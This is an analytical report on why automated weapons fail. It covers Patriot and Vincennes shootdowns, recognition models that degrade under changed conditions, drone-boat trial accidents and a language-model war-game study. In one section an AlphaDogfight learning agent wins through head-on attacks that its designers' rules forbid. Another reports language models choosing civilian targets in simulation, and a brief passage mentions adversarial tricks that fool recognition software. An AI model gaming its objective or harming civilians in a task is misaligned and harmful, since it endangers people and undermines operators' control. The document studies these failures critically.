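Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system meant to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and ambiguous radar tracks. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased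 with the system after the war that it began to trust the automatic mode without good reason, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

Hawley also thinks people are bad at supervising automated weapons. An operator with little to do loses track of the situation and is slow to step in when something goes wrong. The general who asked the laboratory to investigate described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the same general complained of crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Pre-war training made things worse by rewarding crews for carrying out drills by rote. Hawley recommends longer training on difficult cases, but he is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

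There is good evidence that overtrust was a cause. The British inquiry found that the Army trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. But it is hard to know how much difference a more sceptical crew would have made. On the night the Tornado was shot down, a crew that doubted the symbol would have had few ways to check it within a minute. Their best option would have been to wait, which was dangerous if the missile was real. Trust in the system also served Patriot crews well when they engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

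Hawley has a personal stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. He recalls that a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". The laboratory published a version only in 2005, and that version doesn't show how specific the original warning was.

### What tests had already revealed

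The Patriot accidents mostly count against the claim that such weapons fail in ways nobody foresaw. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted IFF mode was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had revealed it. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley reports that operational tests between the two Iraq wars had produced some of the same kinds of incidents. Pilots also knew about the problem, and according to *Machine Failing* they feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The ghost tracks are a better example of a surprise, because interference between neighbouring radars would have been hard to discover during development.

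Hawley thinks specialists in human performance can predict the kinds of error that an automated system will cause, but are very poor at predicting when the errors will happen or how many there will be. That could help explain why the warnings had so little effect, because an official with a fixed budget has to weigh a known defect whose failure rate is unknown against many others.

*Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon bought software. Contractors fixed the requirements first, and soldiers tried the system only near the end, when it was too late or too expensive to change the design. An earlier Patriot failure fits this explanation. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had been running so long that a timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the error and had written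 a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long without restarting it.

After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. The Army later responded to that year's accidents by adding checks on firing decisions and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the test script.

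The senior officer who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

### Correct data, misread

The crew of the USS Vincennes made almost the opposite mistake, believing something different from the correct information in their system. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. On 3 July 1988, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military jets also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

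The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The first error concerned the airliner's IFF signal. The tapes contain only the airliner's civilian code, but an operator who selected the aircraft on his console saw a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved. He had left it set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried signals unusually far.

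The crew now believed that a fighter was approaching. In the last minute before launch, one operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, but the tapes record a steady climb to 13,500 feet. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he was busy with the gunboats for much of that time. His chief adviser on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

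Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. Investigators also thought the operator might have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude.

*Machine Failing* describes another possibility, based on a later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, but the computer may have automatically changed it to 4131, a number entered by another ship, the USS Sides. The old number then went to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. A crew member who asked for 4474 would have received data for an aircraft that really was descending.

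The inquiry ruled out a related error, in which two aircraft have the same track number at the same time, but its timeline gives Dotterway's theory some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at no more than about 385 knots, yet two crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450. The similarity to 448 could be a coincidence, and the theory doesn't explain why nobody noticed the correct altitude on the other consoles.

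The display made any of these mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only in a small read-out on each console. The read-out also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare figures taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

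Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner.

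Officials released only a 53-page unclassified version of the inquiry's report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The published text omits most of the rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot fully check the inquiry's opinion that the captain applied those rules correctly.

The captain of the Vincennes turned the firing key himself, so the ship was not acting as an autonomous weapon. Its missiles hit the aircraft he had chosen. The operator who left his IFF equipment pointed at the airfield misjudged what part of the system would do. The displays worked as designed but did not give the captain the information he most needed, so the requirement they met did not serve its purpose.

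Earlier tests had little chance of exposing these problems. Congress's audit office found that crews in Aegis sea trials could work out roughly where and when the test threats would appear. Its report came out three weeks after the accident but was based on earlier interviews. The US Department of Defense inquiry recommended that the Navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. It also recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners.

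Telling the Patriot crew to be more sceptical of the computer might have kept them from shooting down the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to give the computer's data more weight than their colleagues' shouted reports. A useful rule would have to specify which data operators should check and allow them time to check it.

### A disputed cause at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. An early report in the Mail & Guardian described a computerised gun swinging wildly and spraying hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that technicians had just repaired the gun and that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second (*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, Mail & Guardian,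 2007). A gun would have to fire 1,600 shells per second to fire even 200 in that time, so the two accounts cannot both be right.

The army stopped firing all its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns until investigators found the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly. In January 2008 Lekota announced that a board of inquiry had found a mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the failure involved the lever that selects between hand and motor operation. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that a police investigation reached the same conclusion and that both bodies ruled out negligence and software.

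Kirsten (2008), in *Accident investigation*, records that the board convened a committee of technical specialists to examine the failure. The government withheld the full report as too sensitive, and Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* describes an opposition party's call for its publication. The public therefore has an official conclusion without the measurements and tests behind it.

ITWeb published a conflicting claim from a man named Young, who said he had seen one of these guns "go out of control several times" during earlier trials. He also said he had been told that the manufacturer had warned against making the gun fully automatic, and that South Africa had automated it anyway. If he was right, a serious fault had appeared in trials years before the accident, and the system failed a basic safety requirement. But this is one person's recollection, and part of it is second-hand.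 If the official finding is right, the Lohatla accident was an ordinary mechanical failure and came from none of the four sources of the gap. The accident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons unless South Africa publishes the report and it identifies the gun's automation as a cause.

### How often, and for which weapons

An inquiry begins with an accident, so it normally contains no count of the times when the weapon worked. The Patriot accidents are a partial exception. During the 30 days of the campaign, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. Patriot looks much safer when the accidents are compared with the number of coalition flights, which the Defense Science Board puts at 41,000, or 20,500 for each friendly aircraft shot down.

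A short formula explains how both figures can be true. If $N$ friendly flights each have a probability $p$ of drawing fire, and the system also engages $M$ real missiles, the expected share of engagements that are mistaken is roughly

$$\frac{Np}{Np+M}.$$

With $N$ at 41,000, $p$ at one in 20,500 and $M$ at nine, the share is two in 11. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and nothing else had changed, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The software's error rate would be the same in both cases, but an operator facing nine missiles would have much better reason to doubt a warning than one facing 900. The board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war it was in.

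A commander cannot work out from these figures how often Patriot misidentifies an aircraft. Some flights never came near a battery and others passed several, and nobody published a count of wrong classifications that did not lead to a launch. With only two events, chance alone would make the data compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700, even if the events were independent. There is no comparable estimate for Aegis of how often crews misread correct data without firing.

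The accidents also involved software that followed rules written by people. The British inquiry could read the criteria that the Tornado had met and say that they should have been tighter. After a similar accident involving a learned recognition model, an investigator could reproduce the wrong answer but would probably find no single rule to tighten. The findings about crews apply more easily to weapons that use learned models, because an operator with one minute to decide and no second source of information is in much the same position whether a written rule or a trained model produced the symbol on the screen.

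## Controlled experiments on target recognition and learned behaviour

In a controlled experiment, researchers change a condition, keep the software the same and measure how its output changes. This makes the cause of a failure easier to identify than after an accident, when investigators have to work out which of many conditions was responsible. Most published experiments of this kind test target recognition, because researchers can run a recognition model on thousands of images without flying or firing anything.

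### The missile detector

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second sensor's data, though its stated confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

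Simpson gave these figures in spoken remarks, without published data. He did not say how many images the test used, how accurate the program had been at first, or whether the 90 per cent was an average. A small sample would make the accuracy estimate imprecise. If the program got five of 20 images right, for example, that result would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent.

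The test also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which of them caused the drop. A 2026 article in Air Force Times reports the result as 25 per cent accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a switch between two sets of sensor data, not use in the field.

The same article repeats Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 for Maven, the military's main AI targeting platform. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts correctly identified 84 per cent. The article gives no human figure for bad weather, so part of Maven's drop may come from images that human analysts could not have read either.

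### Where the confidence comes from

A recognition model is "calibrated" if its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in changed conditions, gives the example of predictions with a score of 0.8 that are correct about 80 per cent of the time. To measure calibration, researchers sort the predictions into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average difference,

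$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions. If every score in Simpson's test was close to 0.9, the error was about 65 percentage points.

Smaller versions of this problem appear even on easy tasks. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calibrated a model that read digits from post and house numbers. Its calibration error was 1.5 points on familiar images and 16.2 points on another collection of handwritten digits.

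The overconfidence is less surprising once one knows how many models compute their scores. The model first gives each possible label $k$ a raw score $z_k$, then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two labels, "missile" and "no missile", a lead of 2.2 in the raw scores gives a confidence of 90 per cent. The formula that converts scores to confidence only compares the labels' scores. It does not measure whether the image resembles the training data, so a strange image can produce a large lead as easily as a familiar one.

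Engineers can rescale the scores to match the model's accuracy on a set of labelled images. This works for similar images, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that it is difficult to repeat for new conditions without labelled images from them. A rule that a weapon may attack only when its score exceeds 0.85 therefore offers little protection against distribution shift. If all the scores in Simpson's test were near 0.9, every wrong answer would have passed such a rule.

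### New places and new cameras

Published studies provide the data that Simpson's account lacks. They usually test detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give the box a score. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Accepting boxes with lower scores usually raises recall and reduces precision, so researchers combine the two across all score thresholds into one number, average precision, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A fall in average precision on the same images means that the detector has become worse, but an average precision of 60 does not mean that it is right 60 per cent of the time.

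In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested how well car detectors trained on images from one country work in another. The team, from institutions including Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, labelled cars in aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand and of Utah, both at a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel. Four detectors trained on the New Zealand images scored between 53.1 and 63.2 in Utah. When trained on Utah images instead, each scored at least 25.7 points higher.

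Only the training images differed, while the detectors and the test area stayed the same, which supports the conclusion that the change in images caused the drop in performance. The experiment can't show which differences between the two places mattered. Utah has sandy, rocky ground and more off-road vehicles, while most of the New Zealand cars were on orderly streets. Nobody had hidden the cars, so an ordinary change of place was enough to cause a large drop.

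Fang and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that accept both images and text, which helps show whether such a model would do better in a drone than a small specialised one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found 26 per cent of the Utah cars, and only about 7 per cent of the boxes it drew were correct. The specialised detectors, once adapted to Utah, reached at least 63 per cent on both measures. But companies have since released much stronger general-purpose models, so this result may no longer hold.

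A drone that searches for vehicles at night would probably use an infrared camera, which records heat. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a vehicle detector on three collections of infrared drone images. It scored 63.3 on new images from those collections, but only 50.8 and 25.6 on two unfamiliar collections. The collection with the lowest score was filmed from 5 to 20 metres up, whereas most of the training images were filmed from 80 to 120 metres.

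In the worse case, the detector lost 38 points when conditions changed. Adding infrared images from that collection to the training data raised its score by about 27 points, to 52.3, so unfamiliarity explains only that part of the loss. The rest may be because the images are harder or because there were too few of them to learn from. In the other collection, the detector reached 67.5 with local training images, so unfamiliarity lowered its score by 17 points, rather than the 12 or 13 that a comparison with its original score suggests.

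Eker and colleagues recovered part of the loss without any local infrared images. They used generative AI to turn colour photographs from the new collections into artificial infrared images, then trained the detector on these and on greyscale versions of the photographs. The best scores rose to 62.4 and 41.6. The greyscale versions alone gave more than half of this improvement on the easier collection and about half on the harder one. Much of what the detector had lacked was therefore training on the scenes and viewing angles, rather than on how hot an engine looks. An army could prepare a detector in the same way if it had suitable photographs of the place before the fighting started.

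### Camouflage and deception

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on 190 new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches and other foliage lowered the score most, followed by netting. Multi-spectral camouflage, which also aims to hide a vehicle from sensors other than ordinary cameras, had a smaller effect, perhaps because it left the vehicle's outline visible.

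These were mostly close-up photographs taken from the ground, in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A drone at altitude would also have to find the vehicle, so the experiment does not measure how well the detector would work from the air. It also does not compare the same vehicle with and without its camouflage, so other differences between the two sets of photographs could explain some of the fall.

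Average precision also doesn't separate mistakes that endanger friendly soldiers from those that don't, since both can lower the score. The test included American M1A2 and German Leopard 2 tanks as well as the Russian T-90. If a detector mistakes an M1A2 for a Leopard 2, a weapon searching for Russian tanks can still ignore it, but if the detector mistakes a Leopard 2 for a T-90, the weapon may attack a friendly crew.

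The researchers then used an AI image editor to paint camouflage onto the training photographs. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without a clear loss on uncovered ones. Drawing plain black bars across the photographs raised it to 62.6, so a good part of the benefit came from teaching the detector to recognise partly hidden vehicles. The editor imitated multi-spectral camouflage poorly until the team trained it on real examples. An army can prepare a detector this way for camouflage it expects, but an enemy has a reason to use a different kind.

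The soldiers who camouflaged these vehicles did not need to know anything about the detector, but an opponent who understands how a model makes its decisions may be able to do more than hide. Popular Science describes researchers who stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, which led recognition software to classify it as an iPod. Others altered a speed limit sign and got a Tesla to accelerate to 85 miles per hour. Such tricks could make a weapon overlook its target or attack something harmless. These demonstrations show that deception is possible, but their success depends on the attacker's effort and knowledge of the software. This is also why engineers hire people to attack their own systems before an enemy does.

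### Darkness, smoke and glare

Researchers can isolate the effect of weather by digitally altering a photograph and comparing the detector's output before and after. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), both from Flower Mound High School in Texas, did this in *AegisBench* for drones that search for missing people. They applied nine simulated conditions, each at three strengths, to two public collections of aerial photographs. They tested three detectors of different designs and set each one's score threshold in advance on clear images, as a team in the field would have to.

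In clear images, the three detectors found between 75 and 89 per cent of the people. When the light was reduced to about 1/22 of its original level, roughly a dim dusk, none of them found anyone in either collection. Lowering the detection threshold would hardly have helped, because average precision, which covers every threshold, was also close to zero.

The exact zero may be partly due to how the researchers simulated darkness. They therefore ran one of the detectors on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk and at night, and it found two of the 759 people in them. That is consistent with the simulation, but the photographs show lit city streets rather than the staged rescue scenes the detector was trained on, and the researchers did not test it on the same streets by day. Training on mildly darkened images let the detector find 19 per cent of people at the simulated dusk, but only four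 of the 759 in the real photographs. A developer who had tested only on simulated images would have overestimated the improvement.

The consequences of a missed detection depend on what the weapon was meant to detect. A drone that fails to detect its target at dusk will not attack. But a drone may also check for people near a fuel truck and call off the attack if it detects any. If it misses them, the strike goes ahead, and the operator cannot tell from the detector's output whether the road is empty or too dark to detect anyone.

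Simulated sun glare on water caused the opposite error, raising one detector's false detections from 33 to 655 across 862 images. A weapon that attacks people could treat each false detection as a target.

People may also find it hard to guess which conditions are dangerous. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39 per cent of people in the smoke and 6 per cent in the dust. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag's *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested how fog affects ground-based cameras used to detect drones. The thickest fog reduced average precision by 96 per cent, but surprisingly, most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. A test that compared only clear air with thick fog would have missed where the detector became unreliable. Training with foggy images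 helped at every fog level but lowered the clear-sky score by 9 per cent.

A commander can't read a failure rate off any of these results. If a share $w_c$ of missions takes place in condition $c$, and the detector's recall there is $r_c$, its overall recall is

$$R=\sum_c w_c r_c.$$

An experiment can measure a detector's recall in each condition, $r_c$, but the share of missions flown in that condition, $w_c$, depends on the war. One of the detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested had a recall of 0.89 in clear images and zero at simulated dusk. A unit that flew one mission in ten at dusk and the rest in clear conditions would get an average recall of 0.80, and a unit that flew half its missions at dusk would get 0.45. An enemy who learned about the weakness could lower the average by moving at dusk.

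Even with the right weights, recall in single photographs would not measure the rate of wrong strikes. A drone films the same truck in hundreds of frames from changing angles, which may correct an error or repeat it. The number of false alarms also depends on how rare real targets are. The experiments do show that changes in place, viewing angle, light and appearance can each make recognition much worse, even when the software works exactly as built.

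### A program that learned to win dogfights

Recognition software only identifies objects, but other programs learn how to act, usually through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program (the "agent") tries many actions in a simulation, and a training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The agent can score well in a way its designers did not want. Colonel Hamilton's story about the drone that killed its operator was an invented example, but a milder case had occurred in a real competition three years earlier.

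In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters, armed only with guns, against each other. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It won largely by flying straight at him and firing as the two aircraft closed. Air Force rules forbid such head-on attacks in training because the aircraft might collide.

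A hypothetical example shows why an agent might learn this. Suppose a head-on attack wins 70 per cent of fights, loses 20 per cent and ends in a collision in 10 per cent, while a more patient attack wins 55 per cent and never causes a collision. If a win earns one point and every other result earns nothing, the head-on attack averages 0.70 points and the patient one 0.55. With a penalty of $c$ points for each collision, the head-on attack averages $0.70-0.10c$, so the agent should prefer the patient attack only if $c$ is greater than 1.5. The designers have to decide how many wins would justify losing an aircraft, and if they set the penalty too low, the agent's behaviour won't change.

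Whether Heron's agent served its purpose depends on what that purpose was. It did what it should in a simulated contest. If the aim was to develop a program that could fly near human pilots, its tactics were unsuitable, and the fault lay in a requirement that rewarded winning and gave too little weight to survival. A commander might accept the risk of a collision if the aircraft were cheap and had nobody on board.

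The contest is better evidence than Hamilton's story because training actually produced the behaviour. But it was one contest under artificial rules, and the simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which real sensors would not. The problem was also easy to spot because the aircraft visibly flew at each other. DARPA later put learned agents into a real jet, the X-62A, where a collision would have had real consequences.

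In a later Air Force experiment, speed alone made an algorithm look better than it was. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that the algorithm took 10 seconds to produce a plan matching weapons to targets, compared with 16 minutes for a human. But Major General Robert Claude said that some of the plans were not viable, for instance because they proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. He did not say how many, so it is unclear whether officers would have saved time after checking the plans.

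### Language models in a simulated war

In October 2025 Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute published *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study of how language models choose military targets. He ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions, in which language models played the nations and chose from a catalogue of actions over several turns. He compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, none of which he had adapted for military use.

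Drinkall counted how often the models chose civilian targets, and how often they chose "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. He also gave the actions simulated casualty values to measure how much civilian harm a model would tolerate. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini's 0.90. The average casualty value across the study rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

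The difference between the models is the most useful result. They faced the same kinds of crisis with the same choices, so an armed force that picked one model over another would probably have got different advice in this setting. The absolute numbers are much less informative because they depend on which actions the catalogue offered. If half of those actions had been strikes on civilian objects, a model choosing at random would have selected many of them. The rise in casualty values could reflect greater tolerance of harm or the way the simulated crises escalated.

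The study is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Its models chose among actions described in words, whereas a drone's recognition model has to decide whether some pixels show a tanker. A model that selects a civilian target from a list has made a bad choice, which better recognition of trucks would not fix. A drone that strikes a milk tanker may simply have misidentified it, without any preference for civilian targets. The study's strikes were also simulated, and a model might choose differently if it had reason to think they were real.

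Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and companies have replaced all three models with much more capable ones. His method is more relevant to software that advises commanders, a role language models already have. According to Air Force Times, Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance. But the effect on actual strikes would depend on how often officers followed the advice, which a simulation without officers cannot measure.

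## Military trials and exercises

Military trials of a whole drone can fail because of the engine, the radio links, other companies' software or the operators, all of which experiments on recognition models leave out. In the American trials of 2025 whose failures became public, the known causes were all among these. None was a mistake in choosing a target, but the software was allowed to choose a target in only a few of the trials.

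### The drone boats off California

In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a $1 billion programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. One of its boats was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat from BlackSea Technologies. L3Harris and Anduril each made software that let the boat operate on its own. Three Navy trials of drone boats off California went wrong between May and July 2025.

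In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats. More than a dozen of them, running Anduril's Lattice software, did not follow their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The Wall Street Journal's investigation, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, describes the boats as "dead" in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels. Navy personnel worked through the night and were still towing the boats to shore at nine the next morning.

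Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. Both statements may be true, since the sailors were describing what could happen if the boats went out again unchanged.

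Anduril blamed a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports the company's view that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to appear. In a hypothetical example of such a problem, a boat's own controller stops the engine if it doesn't receive a message every second, while another company's software sends a message only to change course. Each program works as specified, but the boat stops whenever it travels in a straight line.

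The second accident happened on 23 June, as support vessels towed GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor. The engines were in neutral, and operators were not supposed to enable the autonomy software until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that removed the lock on its autonomous mode. The software, made by L3Harris, required the boat to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but a rope tied it to the vessel in front. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

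The drone boat sped off, slowed, accelerated again and swung from side to side across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He had no way to take control of the drone, which then turned round and sped towards the overturned towboat. Another captain steered his boat into the drone's path while a third crew pulled the man out. He escaped serious injury. The episode lasted about three minutes.

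The rope was probably shorter than 80 metres, in which case the boat could not keep the distance its rule required, however hard it pulled. That would explain the first part of its behaviour. The rule makes sense on the open sea but did not suit a boat under tow. The operator's mistake explains why the autonomy was on, but neither the mistake nor the rule explains why the boat turned back towards the towboat. Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear.

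The Navy had revealed much less at first. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The cause was therefore still publicly unclear that summer. After the investigation, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. These changes make a repeat less likely, but they do not affect how the software behaves if it comes on while the boat is under tow.

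In July a boat built by Saronic stalled during another trial. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit the Saronic boat's starboard side, flew over the deck and landed in the water beyond. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published the story in August 2025. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the moving boat as a GARC, which can run autonomously or by remote control. The published accounts do not establish which mode it was in. If it was running autonomously, its software may have failed to detect the stationary boat, or detected it and planned badly. If someone was steering it remotely, the collision provides little evidence about its software's decisions.

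One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both resulted from a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other people said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and later said that the operator who made the June mistake was not its employee.

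### When stopping is a safeguard

RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that the boats in the May exercise "entered fail-safe mode". If so, part of the system worked, since cutting the engine is usually safer than guessing when software receives instructions it cannot process. The June boat was far more dangerous because it kept moving and the man nearest to it could not stop it.

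The boats should have accepted their instructions in May, but once they had failed to, stopping was probably the right response. Whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings. A boat idling in an empty bay at noon endangers nobody, but at night among other vessels it is an obstacle, and the July collision began with a stalled boat. An aircraft has no equivalent response, because a drone that cuts its engine in the air will come down.

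In a war, boats that stop on the way could also ruin an attack. An enemy who learned what makes the boats stop could stop them on purpose. Engineers can make the software more tolerant of odd instructions, but then it will sometimes carry on when it should stop. The right balance for an unarmed boat in a trial is unlikely to be right for an armed one in a war.

If each of the 30 boats had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping itself that night, the chance of 13 or more doing so would be less than one in a billion. A shared cause is a much better explanation, which makes the May exercise an instance of the fleet-wide failure that Scharre warned about. The failure was mild because the boats all did something fairly safe, but it could have been far worse if the shared cause had made a dozen boats accelerate.

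### Altius and Ghost

Anduril also makes the Altius, a winged drone that can conduct surveillance or carry munitions, and the Ghost, a reconnaissance aircraft that looks like a small helicopter. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, published in November 2025, draws on an Air Force test summary and interviews with more than a dozen people. That month, an aircraft released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to the ground in a separate test soon afterwards.

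Both aircraft had already had trouble in Ukraine. Anduril sent about 40 Ghosts early in the war, and Russian electronic warfare disrupted them badly enough to frustrate the soldiers using them. According to one of Reuters' sources, the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could interfere with a flight plan. Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023. RazomUA reports that these often lost communications and could not strike their targets, and that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024.

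This was distribution shift caused by lost signals rather than unfamiliar images. Anduril's spokesperson replied, plausibly, that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. The company has said that electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent. It redesigned the Ghost and delivered the new model, the Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. It says the Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests.

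Other users have been happier. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had said it was satisfied with a later delivery of Altius drones, bought for use in the Black Sea. A spokesperson for the US Army's 10th Mountain Division said the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, heat and high altitude, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold. Anduril adds that one of the division's brigades flew it for more than 200 hours. The company says the brigade did "300 percent" better against the opposing force than units without it, but that figure means little without a definition of "better".

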